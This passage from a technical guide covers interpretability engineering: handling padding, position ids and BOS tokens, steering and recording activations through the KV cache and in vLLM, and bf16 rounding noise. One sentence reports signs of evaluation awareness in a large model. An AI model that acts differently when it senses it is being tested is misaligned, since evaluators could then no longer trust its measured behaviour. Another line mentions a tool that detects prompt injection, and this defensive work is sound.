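| C | When Mary and John met, John spoke to | 9 | 6 | 8 |

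B needs two padding tokens and C needs five. The attention mask has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token, and the model uses it to stop heads attending to padding. The position ids tell the model which position each token has in its own prompt. They are the running total of the mask minus one, with negative values raised to 0:

```
Right padding
mask  A   1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
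      B   1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  0  0
      C   1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  0  0  0  0  0
ids   A   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13
      B   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 11 11
      C   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  8  8  8  8  8

Left padding
mask  A   1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
      B   0  0  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
      C   0  0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
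ids   A   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13
      B   0  0  0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11
      C   0  0  0  0  0  0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

The last real token is at indices 13, 11 and 8 with right padding, and at 13 in all three rows with left padding. Code that uses −1 for the last token, or 9 for S2, gets the following:

| Index | Padding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | right | "to" | padding | padding |
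| −1 | left | "to" | "to" | "to" |
| 9 | right | "John" (S2) | "a" | padding |
| 9 | left | "John" (S2) | "John" (S2) | "met" |

With right padding, a padding token can attend to the whole prompt before it, so its vector contains information about Mary and John and looks plausible. The error in the last row of the table is also easy to miss because a spot check of A and B would pass.

This code finds the last real token with either kind of padding:

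```python
position_ids = (mask.cumsum(-1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
index = torch.arange(mask.shape[1], device=mask.device)
last = (mask * index).argmax(-1)
rows = torch.arange(len(last), device=mask.device)
final = resid[rows, last]
```

For S2, add the number of padding tokens on the left to its index in the unpadded prompt.

Right padding is simpler for a single pass over finished text, because real tokens never attend to anything after them and the padding cannot affect them. The old TransformerLens loader pads on the right by default and usually doesn't build a mask when it does, as the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* shows. Generation needs left padding, because the model continues from the last column. The new loader forces left padding when it generates from a batch, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. An experimenter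 who finds S2 in a right-padded pass and then steers at the same index during generation will steer the wrong position in every prompt shorter than the longest in the batch.

If a left-padded batch is run without its attention mask, the model treats the padding as text. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately to ten chat models, with up to 128 padding tokens. Activations drifted most in Llama 2 and two small Qwen models, and little in Gemma. The models' refusal directions, which are steering vectors computed from harmful and harmless prompts, drifted in much the same way.

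A mask may not be enough for models with recurrent layers, which pass a running state from token to token. *MaBERT* (2026), a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers, sets padded positions to zero before each recurrent layer and again after each block, so that padding doesn't contaminate the state that real tokens use.

### What wrong position ids do

Position ids can be wrong even when the mask is correct. In the forum thread *Batch generation with GPT2*, the developer who fixed batched generation for GPT-2 explains that the model used to number every column from 0, including padding. The fix applies to `generate`. Another user in the same thread points out that a direct call to the model still doesn't compute the ids from the mask. Most interpretability code calls the model directly, so it's safest to pass `position_ids` explicitly.

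If left-padded prompt C uses column numbers as position ids, GPT-2 adds the learned vector for position 5 to "When" instead of position 0's, and every activation in the prompt changes from the first layer on. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, the forum user wangkuiyi added four padding tokens before "Hello, my dog is cute" with a correct mask. GPT-2's continuation changed from a sentence about a puppy to "hello" repeated ten times, and a reply attributed the change to the position ids.

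The size of the drop in performance from a shift of four positions is a little surprising, because when Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of certain heads from sentences with longer openings into the originals, the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). Those heads seem to depend on the distance between the two mentions of a name, which a shift doesn't change. However, the longer sentences still had a real token at position 0. In the padded prompt, the mask hides position 0, which many heads rely on as a place to attend when they are otherwise inactive.

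Rotary positions are much less sensitive. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, the match between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ is

$$(R_t q) \cdot (R_s k) = q \cdot R_{s-t}\, k$$

With rotary positions, attention depends on position only through the distance $s - t$. Adding 5 to every position changes nothing except rounding, so a left-padded Llama prompt can have the wrong position ids and still produce the right activations. All the models Himelstein and colleagues tested use rotary positions, so the drift they measured must have come from attending to the padding.

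Position ids matter when they shift unevenly, because the distances between tokens change. Suppose the code numbers prompt C correctly from 0 to 8, then gives the first generated token its column number, 14, instead of 9. Its distance from the final "to" is now 6 instead of 1. Patching can cause the same error. A key recorded after rotation includes its original position, so copying it into a run with different padding and different ids changes its distance from every query.

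### Means and probe data

The three prompts have 35 real tokens in an array of 42 positions. If a coordinate is 1 on every real token and 7 on every padding token, averaging over the whole array gives 2 instead of 1. The correct average uses the mask $m$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_{b,t} m_{b,t}\, x_{b,t}}{\sum_{b,t} m_{b,t}}$$

Selecting the non-padding positions with `resid[mask.bool()]` is better than multiplying by the mask. With left padding, a padding token has no tokens to attend to, so some attention code returns NaN, and multiplying NaN by zero still gives NaN. Padding can also distort each example's gradient.

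Padding in a probe's training data can inflate its accuracy. If the false statements in a dataset are shorter than the true ones, they get more padding, and a probe can score well by labelling padding vectors false. The number of padding tokens also depends on which prompts share a batch, so shuffling the dataset would change the result.

### Beginning-of-sequence tokens and chat templates

Many models are trained with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of the text. TransformerLens adds one by default even for most models trained without it, because attention heads tend to attend to position 0 when they have nothing else to attend to. The extra token moves S2 in prompt A from index 9 to index 10. Since version 2.11, TransformerLens has left BOS off by default for Qwen, so a script with fixed indices can be right for Llama and off by one for Qwen. Tokenising only a fragment of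 a prompt with BOS switched on causes the same error. The library's `get_token_position` function avoids counting by hand, but by default it returns the first match, which here is S1.

BOS can also be mistaken for padding. GPT-2 has no padding token, so TransformerLens uses the end-of-text token for both padding and BOS. Code that builds a mask by comparing each token with the padding token will mask out the real BOS as well. The mask that the tokeniser returns doesn't have this problem.

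In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger at the first position than at any other. Suppose one coordinate is 3,000 at BOS and close to 0 at the 14 tokens of prompt A. Its mean over the 15 positions is about 200, and a steering vector built from such means would mostly reflect prompt length. Removing BOS doesn't solve this, because the large values often appear at the first ordinary word instead. Unless the experiment is about the first position, it makes sense to exclude that position from means, probe data and measures of reconstruction error.

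Chat templates add markers around each message to show who is speaking, and some insert a default system prompt, so the user's first word may be at index 4 in one model and index 30 in another. The template usually also adds markers after the user's message to open the model's reply, so index −1 returns the last of these markers instead of the user's last word. That marker can be a good place to read what the model is about to do, but a vector computed there isn't interchangeable with one from the end of the user's text. A template often includes BOS already, so tokenising the formatted text with default settings can add a second one.

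### Prompts with different structures

Natural text doesn't follow templates, so the code has to search for the tokens it needs. Hugging Face's fast tokenisers can return each token's start and end in the original string, which allows a search by character:

```python
text = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
enc = tokenizer(text, return_offsets_mapping=True)
start = text.rindex("John")               # last mention
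end = start + len("John")
span = [i for i, (a, b) in enumerate(enc["offset_mapping"])
        if a < end and b > start]
```

Here `span` is `[9]`. If the name were split into two tokens, `span` would contain both. The code tests for overlap instead of an exact match because some tokenisers include the leading space in the token. For a chat prompt, the search should run on the text after formatting, since the user's words may also appear in the system prompt.

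When a name spans several tokens, a probe can read the activation at the last one, which can carry information about the whole name. Patching is harder if the source name has one token and the destination name has two. Copying the activation from last token to last token is reasonable, but it leaves the destination name's first token unchanged, and later heads can still attend to it. Choosing pairs of names with the same number of tokens avoids the problem.

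Haklay and colleagues use labelled spans to find circuits, sets of components and connections that together perform a task. Automatic methods usually add up a connection's effects over all positions. Opposite effects then cancel, so a connection with an effect of +5 at S2 and −5 at END scores 0 and is left out of the circuit. Small effects also accumulate, so a connection with an effect of 1 at each of 14 positions outranks one with an effect of 10 at END alone. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task with and without cancellation. The top 1% differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method on different subsets of the data. For accumulation, the differences were 17.5% and 3.6%.

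Their own method scores each connection separately at each position, including connections that carry information from one position to another. To combine prompts of different lengths, they define a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that covers the whole prompt. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both fill the span "Subject". The score of a connection $e$ between spans is

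$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ contains the connections between individual tokens of prompt $x$ that fall within those spans, and $g_x$ is their estimated effect.

On three tasks, in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the circuits with positions reproduced the full model's top token about as often as circuits without positions did, with far fewer connections. On the task with years, the reduction was orders of magnitude. Some of the reduction comes from how connections are counted, because a circuit without positions must include a connection at every position even if it matters at only one. Still, the smaller circuit is a more precise claim about how the model works.

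Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas and label the prompts. The share of prompts with a valid labelling ranged from 48.1% to 100% across runs, so they ran the procedure three times and kept the best run. The schemas worked better when Claude also received a list of the tokens that most affected the studied model's output. With this list, Claude separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-designed schema did, instead of putting all four in one span.

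A schema requires every sentence to have the same spans in the same order. Sentences that name John before Mary need their own schema, because merging IO and S1 into one span would mix the two signals that the experiment is meant to separate. Some tasks have no common order. *InversionView* (2024) discusses a model that counts characters, where the relevant positions differ for every input. Researchers would learn little about how the model counts from one circuit for all inputs, and they would need to do further work to interpret a separate circuit for each input.

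### Running each prompt alone and in a batch

Most of these errors show up when the same prompt is run alone and then in a padded batch. The activations at its non-padding tokens should match to within the noise floor, which is the difference that rounding alone causes between two otherwise identical runs. This test should run in fp32, like the comparison with the original model.

```python
batch = tokenizer(prompts, padding=True, return_tensors="pt")
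mask = batch.attention_mask
ids = (mask.cumsum(-1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
together = model(batch.input_ids, attention_mask=mask, position_ids=ids,
                 output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states

for b, prompt in enumerate(prompts):
    single = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
    alone = model(**single, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
    for layer, (x, y) in enumerate(zip(together, alone)):
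        diff = x[b, mask[b].bool()] - y[0]
        print(b, layer, diff.abs().max().item())
```

For GPT-2, a mismatch at layer 0 points to the position ids, because the residual stream there is just the token embedding plus the position embedding. If layer 0 matches but layer 1 doesn't, the attention mask is the likely cause.

The test should cover many amounts of padding. In *Bug Report*, the user atbolsh ran Google's Gemma 4 12B in bf16 on a 282-token prompt containing an image, with 13 different amounts of left padding. In 12 cases no logit moved by more than about 0.7. With seven padding tokens, one logit moved by 40 and the top token changed from an ordinary word to an audio marker, although the mask and position ids were correct. The fault, which Google reproduced, occurred only when the padded length was one more than a multiple of 32, as 289 is. The generated text was still a readable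 description of the image, so the fault looked like ordinary variation between samples.

The test also needs to include everything the experiment attaches to the model. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, the user louislichen had fixed a left-padding mismatch in TransformerLens, but the mismatch came back after they added a transcoder through another library.

This comparison covers every real token, so it can't detect code that selects the wrong one. To catch this error, the experimenter can print the decoded token at each selected index next to its neighbours, for every prompt in the batch. A control run with the index shifted by one token shows whether the measured effect depends on the position.

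## Steering during text generation with vLLM-Lens

During text generation, the key-value (KV) cache lets a model skip tokens it has already processed. The token at a given index can therefore change from one pass to the next, so code that selects the right token in the prompt may select a different one later. vLLM, a widely used engine for fast generation, complicates this further by running many requests together in one array. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built the plugin vLLM-Lens to steer models and record activations in vLLM.

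### How the cache works

A token's key and value depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the model can compute them once and keep them. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France", with four tokens at positions 0 to 3, and the model continues with "is", "Paris" and a full stop.

1. In the first pass, called prefill, the model processes all four prompt tokens. Every attention head stores four keys and four values. The logits at "France" give the next token, "is".
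2. In the second pass, the model processes only "is", at position 4. Each head computes one new query, key and value, adds the key and value to its cache, and compares the query with all five keys. The logits give "Paris".
3. In the third pass, the model processes only "Paris", at position 5, and produces the full stop.

The passes after prefill are called decode passes. If generation ends at the full stop, that token never goes through the model, so the seven tokens of text produce only six activation vectors per layer.

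A hook on the output of a GPT-2 small layer receives the following:

| Pass | With cache | Shape | Without cache | Shape | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The" to "France" | (1, 4, 768) | "The" to "France" | (1, 4, 768) | "is" |
| 2 | "is" | (1, 1, 768) | "The" to "is" | (1, 5, 768) | "Paris" |
| 3 | "Paris" | (1, 1, 768) | "The" to "Paris" | (1, 6, 768) | full stop |

### Position indices after prefill

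With the cache on, "is" has position 4 in the text but index 0 in the array that the hook receives. Here is what some plausible lines of hook code do to the layer's output `h`:

| Code | Tokens steered with cache | Tokens steered without cache |
|---|---|---|
| `h[:, 3] += v` | "France", then an error in pass 2 | "France" in every pass |
| `h[:, 4:5] += v` | none | "is" in passes 2 and 3 |
| `h[:, 0] += v` | "The", "is" and "Paris" | "The" in every pass |
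| `h[:, -1] += v` | "France", "is" and "Paris" | only the newest token in each pass |

Only the first line raises an error. The second never does anything, because PyTorch returns an empty array for a slice beyond the end. The last line runs a different experiment depending on the cache setting. Without the cache, pass 3 recomputes "France" and "is" unsteered, and only "Paris" receives the vector. With the cache, the effects of steering the two earlier tokens remain.

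A hook can avoid these problems by counting the tokens it has already received:

```python
def steer(v, first, last):
    seen = 0
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        nonlocal seen
        pos = seen + torch.arange(output.shape[1], device=output.device)
        seen += output.shape[1]
        chosen = (pos >= first) & (pos < last)
        return output + chosen[None, :, None] * v
    return hook
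```

This version assumes the cache is on and that the layer returns a plain tensor. Each call to `generate` needs a new hook, because otherwise the count continues from the previous prompt. In a left-padded batch, each prompt's positions also shift by its number of padding tokens. The library nnsight handles generation by step instead. For example, `for step in tracer.iter[:5]` runs the user's code once for each of the first five generated tokens.

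### Why steering persists after it stops

Suppose a hook adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Every later layer $m$ computes that token's key and value from the altered stream:

$$k_t^{(m)} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_t^{(m)}\big)\, W_K^{(m)}, \qquad v_t^{(m)} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_t^{(m)}\big)\, W_V^{(m)}, \qquad m > \ell$$

The cache stores the keys and values altered by steering, and every later token can attend to them, even after the hook is removed. In GPT-2 small, steering a token after the sixth layer changes the keys and values that the last six layers store for it, but not those that the first six store.

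Steering can also persist through the text. If the vector makes the model begin with "Sorry", the model will probably continue with a refusal even if nothing else about the run is unusual. To separate the effect of the text from that of the cache, an experimenter can generate 20 steered tokens, remove the hook, and continue once with the existing cache and once with a cache recomputed from the same text without steering. Any difference between the two continuations, beyond rounding, comes from the stored keys and values. If the continuation with the recomputed cache differs from an unsteered run, that difference comes from the text.

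Persistence causes a serious problem when an engine reuses a cache between requests. vLLM does this by default for prompts that begin with the same text, as Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM*, which describes the engine's code as of August 2025. The engine divides the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a hash, a short identifier, for each complete block. The hash depends on the block's tokens, the previous block's hash and a few optional items, such as the identifier of a fine-tuned adapter. Those items don't include a steering vector, so steered and unsteered prompts with the same tokens get the same hashes.

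If an experiment runs a 40-token prompt unsteered and then again with steering on every prompt token, the second run can reuse two cached blocks, or 32 tokens, from the first. The steering hook then receives only the last eight prompt tokens, so the measured effect is too small. If the steered run comes first, the unsteered baseline may reuse its steered cache instead. A recording hook also misses reused tokens because the model doesn't recompute them.

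The simplest fix is to set `enable_prefix_caching=False`. vLLM also accepts a "cache salt", an extra value that goes into the first block's hash and so affects the hashes of all later blocks. Giving each steering setting its own salt prevents requests with different settings from sharing cached values, while requests with the same setting still can. The salt must be different for each combination of vector, strength, layers and positions, because changing any of these changes the stored values.

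### Steering the prompt, the generated tokens or both

The choice of tokens determines which parts of the output steering can affect. In the example with "The capital of France":

| Tokens steered | Passes in which the hook adds the vector | Can it change the first generated token? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 1 | Yes |
| "France" only | 1 | Yes |
| Generated tokens only | 2 and 3 | No |
| "France" and generated tokens | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes |

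The third row is easy to get wrong. The first new token comes from the logits at the last prompt token, so steering only the generated tokens does not affect it. This matters for refusals, where the first word often determines the rest of the answer.

Many experiments steer every generated token, which may be unnecessary. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last prompt token, five tokens starting with it, or that token and every token after it. They tested two steering methods on four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. Three of the tasks concerned safety, sentiment and politeness, and the other two asked for the final answer to a mathematics problem in a particular format. They measured damage to other abilities with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by the accuracy of the mathematical answers.

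Steering over short spans often achieved most of the behavioural effect of full steering and did less damage, though full steering had a stronger effect in some cases. On the formatting tasks, steering at the start still affected the final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu did not determine whether the effect persisted through stored activations or through the generated text, which the test with two continuations would show.

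A fair comparison has to adjust the strength for each span, because one steered token has less influence than 128 tokens steered equally hard. For a single attention head and a single query, Zhu and Zhu derive the strength at which steering token $j$ alone approximately matches steering a set of tokens $S$ at strength $\lambda$:

$$\beta^* = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the query's attention to token $i$ before steering. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and token $j$ receives 2% of the attention on the steered tokens, the matching strength is 5. A strength of 5 was also the best match among those they tried in OLMo 3 7B. But attention differs between heads and from one generated token to the next, so no single strength matches everywhere. For the behavioural comparison with simple vector addition, they chose the best of four strengths, each ten times the last. This search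 was coarse, so full steering might do better at a strength between two of those tested.

The effect of steering every token can also accumulate. Each new token attends to earlier tokens whose keys and values steering has already changed, and then has the steering vector added to its own activations. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) avoids this by changing the cached keys and values of one token, once, after prefill. Later tokens attend to the altered cache without any further intervention. The paper describes this method as less sensitive to the choice of strength, which seems plausible because it intervenes only once.

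### Comparing cached and uncached runs

A steering hook that tracks positions correctly should give the same logits with and without the cache. The safest test is to generate text with the cache, process the finished text in one pass without it while steering the same positions, and compare the logits. Comparing two separately generated texts is less useful because once one token differs, the model's later inputs differ too.

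```python
layer = model.transformer.h[5]

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(steer(v, 3, 10_000))
out = model.generate(ids, max_new_tokens=20, do_sample=False,
                     output_logits=True, return_dict_in_generate=True)
handle.remove()

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(steer(v, 3, 10_000))
full = model(out.sequences, use_cache=False).logits
handle.remove()

n = ids.shape[1]
cached = torch.stack(out.logits, dim=1)
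print((cached - full[:, n-1:-1]).abs().max().item())
```

The slice starts at `n-1` because the logits at the last prompt token predict the first generated token. If the hook used `h[:, -1]` instead of counting positions, the single pass would steer only the final token and the logits would not match.

The test should run in fp32, because in fp16 rounding alone could be mistaken for a fault in the hook. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared cached and uncached runs of three unsteered models on 600 mathematics problems each. In fp32, the chosen tokens never changed, and the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) was about 0.000000025. In fp16, about 1% of tokens changed, and the average KL divergence was about 0.11.

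### Finding one request in a mixed batch

Decoding is slow mainly because the GPU has to load all the model's weights to compute one token per request. When many requests run together, each load serves all of them. vLLM adds new requests to the batch as others finish, which is known as dynamic or continuous batching. It joins the tokens from all the requests end to end, with no padding. A single pass may contain whole prompts from some requests and one new token each from others.

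Suppose requests A and B are already decoding when C arrives with the prompt "The capital of France". For a model of width 768, a hook receives an array of shape (6, 768):

| Request | Stage | Row numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | decode | 0 |
| B | decode | 1 |
| C | prefill | 2 to 5 |

The batch axis is gone, so `h[:, -1]` no longer selects the last token. It returns the last coordinate of all six vectors.

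According to the institute's announcement, *vLLM-Lens* (2026), the plugin finds each request's rows using `query_start_loc` and `req_ids`, which vLLM keeps for every pass. `query_start_loc` contains the boundaries between requests, here `[0, 1, 2, 6]`, and `req_ids` identifies the request at each position in the batch. The plugin applies each request's operations only to that request's rows, so one batch can contain a steered request, a request whose activations a probe will read, and ordinary requests.

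Steering a particular position takes one more calculation. If a request starts at row $s$, has $c$ tokens in the cache already and contributes $n$ tokens to this pass, position $p$ is at row

$$s + p - c, \qquad \text{provided that } 0 \le p - c < n$$

For "France" in request C, the formula gives row 2 + 3 − 0 = 5. In the next pass, each of the three requests contributes one token, and C has four tokens in the cache. The formula now gives row 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, which belongs to B. Code that omits the range check would steer another request's text without raising an error.

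Users of vLLM-Lens set these options per request. In an example from the package's documentation (Cooney, *vLLM-lens*), a `SteeringVector` object contains the vector, layers, scale and positions, and a `norm_match` option. The example puts a recorded activation into the prompt of an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about activations. The vector has to go at one special token, so placing it one position off would make the oracle's answer meaningless.

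vLLM also differs from Hugging Face in what a layer returns. *VERS* (2026), a study that steers reasoning models in vLLM, notes that the engine keeps the hidden state and the residual as two separate tensors, whose sum is the full residual stream. Adding a fixed vector to either one changes the sum correctly. But a hook that records only the first, or scales a vector to match its length, is using the wrong activation. The hook in *VERS* edits the sum.

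### Several GPUs and surplus tokens

Large models need several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer's weights and computes part of the layer's output. The GPUs then add their parts together and each receives the full sum, so they all have identical copies of the residual stream.

vLLM-Lens has to steer every copy. If it steered only one of four GPUs, the attention heads on that GPU would read the steered stream and those on the other three would read the original. The four copies would also stay different in later layers. For recording, one copy is enough, so the plugin records on the first GPU only and avoids storing the same data four times.

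Activations inside a layer are harder to record because each GPU may have only some of the heads or MLP units. The interpretability company Goodfire also chose the residual stream when it recorded activations from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that the company needed no code to reassemble the pieces because it recorded activations after the GPUs had combined their results.

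vLLM-Lens moves recorded activations to main memory and compresses them without loss. When a request finishes, it also removes surplus vectors. vLLM's scheduler often runs ahead and processes more tokens than the request needs, then discards the extra text. Without the same trimming, an average over the returned activations would include tokens that don't appear in the output.

### Passes that bypass or confuse a hook

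When vLLM starts, it records the GPU operations for a set of batch sizes. To save time, it can then replay each recording, called a CUDA graph, without running the model's Python code again. A PyTorch hook is Python code, so a replay skips it. A forward pass with no matching recording may still run normally, so a hook could steer a long prompt and then do nothing during decoding. The option `--enforce-eager` turns the recordings off.

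Another solution is to make the intervention part of the recording. The plugin described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which IBM researchers maintain, does this by default. It reserves fixed areas of GPU memory for the saved activations, because every replay reuses the same memory addresses. The plugin also supports ordinary PyTorch hooks, but only in eager mode.

vLLM may split a long prompt into chunks and process them in separate passes, even if the user hasn't asked for this. Code that steers the last row of the first pass in order to steer the end of the prompt will then steer the end of the first chunk instead. With chunks of eight tokens, position 12 is the fifth token of the second chunk. The formula above handles this correctly because $c$ is then 8.

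The number of tokens in a pass also doesn't reliably indicate its stage. A prompt's last chunk can have a single token, like a decode pass. If GPU memory runs short, vLLM can discard a request's cache and later recompute it by processing the prompt and the generated tokens together. A hook meant to steer only the prompt would steer the generated tokens too if it treated every long pass as prompt.

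Speculative decoding can put several tokens into one decode pass. A fast method might propose three tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. If it accepts the first and rejects the second, it also discards the third. A recording hook has already received activations for the discarded tokens, so its code must check which tokens were accepted. Leaving speculative decoding off is easiest for a first experiment.

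These faults are hard to see in the output, because a hook that never runs produces normal text. It helps to log the request, layer and position of every intervention and compare the log with the intended list. Audits of this kind in the *VERS* runs confirmed that the vectors reached eligible tokens. A quick test with a very large vector also helps. If the text stays normal, the hook isn't running.

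### How fast vLLM-Lens is

The institute compared vLLM-Lens with other libraries on OPT-30B, a model Meta released in 2022. The task was to generate 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca dataset and record the residual stream at one layer for every token.

| Compared with | Speed of vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face transformers | 8.1 times faster |
| nnsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM | 10.6 times faster |
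| TransformerLens | 44.8 times faster |
| vLLM without recording | about 20% slower |

For the libraries that need a fixed batch size, the institute started at 512 and halved it until the run fitted in GPU memory. Most of the advantage over Hugging Face probably comes from vLLM itself, which *vLLM-Lens* describes as roughly ten times faster.

The developers note in the announcement that they ran all the tests on the Isambard cluster, where they had also tuned vLLM-Lens, and that this may favour their tool. They did not test nnsight's remote service. In a provisional test, a newer version of nnsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four, so the figure of 10.6 is a poor guide to current versions. The benchmark also measured recording, not steering, although the developers expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage when requests in one batch need different operations.

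A second set of timings covers models too large for one machine. The task was to evaluate three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each. The last column multiplies the number of GPUs by the time:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
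| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

These times make it practical to repeat an experiment on a very large model several times in an afternoon. There is no comparison with nnsight at this scale, because the institute's attempts to run nnsight across several machines ran out of memory. Studying very large models can affect the findings. *vLLM-Lens* cites work that found signs of evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

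### Which activations each tool can reach

vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream. This is enough for most steering and probing, but not for patching a single attention head. Adding another hook point means editing the plugin's source code, which its documentation considers a reasonable job for a coding agent.

| Tool | Activations available in vLLM |
|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream |
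| vLLM Hook v1 | Layer outputs, queries and keys; steering of layer outputs |
| interp-engine | 34 standard points, including the residual stream and attention |
| nnsight | Inputs and outputs of the model's modules |

nnsight is the most flexible of the four, but at the time of the vLLM-Lens announcement, its vLLM version could not split a model's layers between machines, and it supported only one release of vLLM.

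vLLM Hook is useful for studying attention. The plugin saves queries and keys and computes the attention weights of chosen heads afterwards, since fast attention code doesn't store them. One of its applications uses these weights to detect prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions.

Published speeds for vLLM Hook differ widely, partly because they measure different tasks. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports that a steering example with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini took 2.71 seconds, compared with 2.67 seconds without steering and 25.12 seconds for steering in Hugging Face. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an earlier version of vLLM Hook recorded every layer's residual stream, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as in plain vLLM. Steering adds a vector already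 on the GPU, while recording had to copy data to main memory and made the model wait for each copy. Yu and colleagues develop DMI-Lib, a competing tool that copies in the background. The change to CUDA graphs in vLLM Hook v1 addresses part of the problem they found.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, released interp-engine in August 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes it as vLLM with 34 hook points that have the same names in every supported architecture. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it completed a generation about 7 times faster than Hugging Face, and its total throughput on many requests was over 40 times higher. It also has a faster mode that uses more GPU memory. Its developers have compared its outputs with those of other libraries on more than 50 models. For work on attention or across several architectures, interp-engine looks like a better starting point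 than extending vLLM-Lens.

vLLM now has a built-in way to save residual-stream activations as well. As ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the makers of DMI-Lib, explains, it works through the speculative decoding code, and the documented method saves activations for prompt tokens only. This suits the collection of training data for a probe, but not a study of how activations change while the model writes.

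More hook points also make recording more likely to change the result. vLLM's compiler can merge neighbouring operations and keep intermediate values at higher precision, but a hook between those operations forces the model to round the values to bf16. Yu and colleagues added read-only hooks to Qwen3-0.6B and found that most left the output identical to the last bit, but those on queries and keys changed it slightly. No hook changed the output in fp32. A baseline for an experiment on queries or keys should therefore have the same hooks attached, with the intervention set to zero.

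## Rounding noise measured with 768 probes

A read-only hook can slightly change a bf16 run, and so can the other prompts in the batch. The batch is harder to control because an engine such as vLLM changes it from one pass to the next. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much activations change when only the batch size or number format differs, and how often this alters a probe's classification.

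### Rounding depends on the order of addition

For bf16, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the gap between neighbouring numbers near a value $w$ as

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

The order in which numbers are added can change their sum, because adding less than half the gap between neighboring representable values leaves a stored number unchanged. Near 100 the gap is $2^{6-7} = 0.5$, so adding 0.2 to 100 twice still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.4, and 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100.5.

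Rounding can also erase a steering vector. If a coordinate of the residual stream stays near 100, adding 0.2 to it at each of ten layers has no effect, while adding 2.0 at one layer has its full effect. Subtracting the stream before the hook from the stream after it shows how much of the vector was added.

Logits between 16 and 32 have a gap of 0.125. If a patch raises the score of "Mary" by 0.05, the bf16 logit stays the same on some prompts and rises by 0.125 on others, so an effect this small can't be read from a single prompt. Converting the logits to fp32 afterwards doesn't help, because the rounding has already happened. It is better to compute the two logits in fp32 from the last normalised vector:

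```python
x = hidden[0, -1].float()          # after the final normalisation
W = model.lm_head.weight
diff = x @ W[mary].float() - x @ W[john].float()
```

This avoids the last rounding step but not the ones in earlier layers.

### Why another batch size gives another order

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the GPU's many cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order in which a kernel adds numbers can depend on the batch size. When the batch has many rows, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With only a few rows, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores and adds the partial results at the end. Splitting a sum groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

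In attention, the grouping can also depend on how many keys are cached. Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 32 and handles cached keys separately from new ones. It needs four blocks if all 128 keys are new, but five if 80 are cached and 48 are new. Prefix caching and splitting a prompt into chunks can therefore change the rounding even if the text and batch size stay the same.

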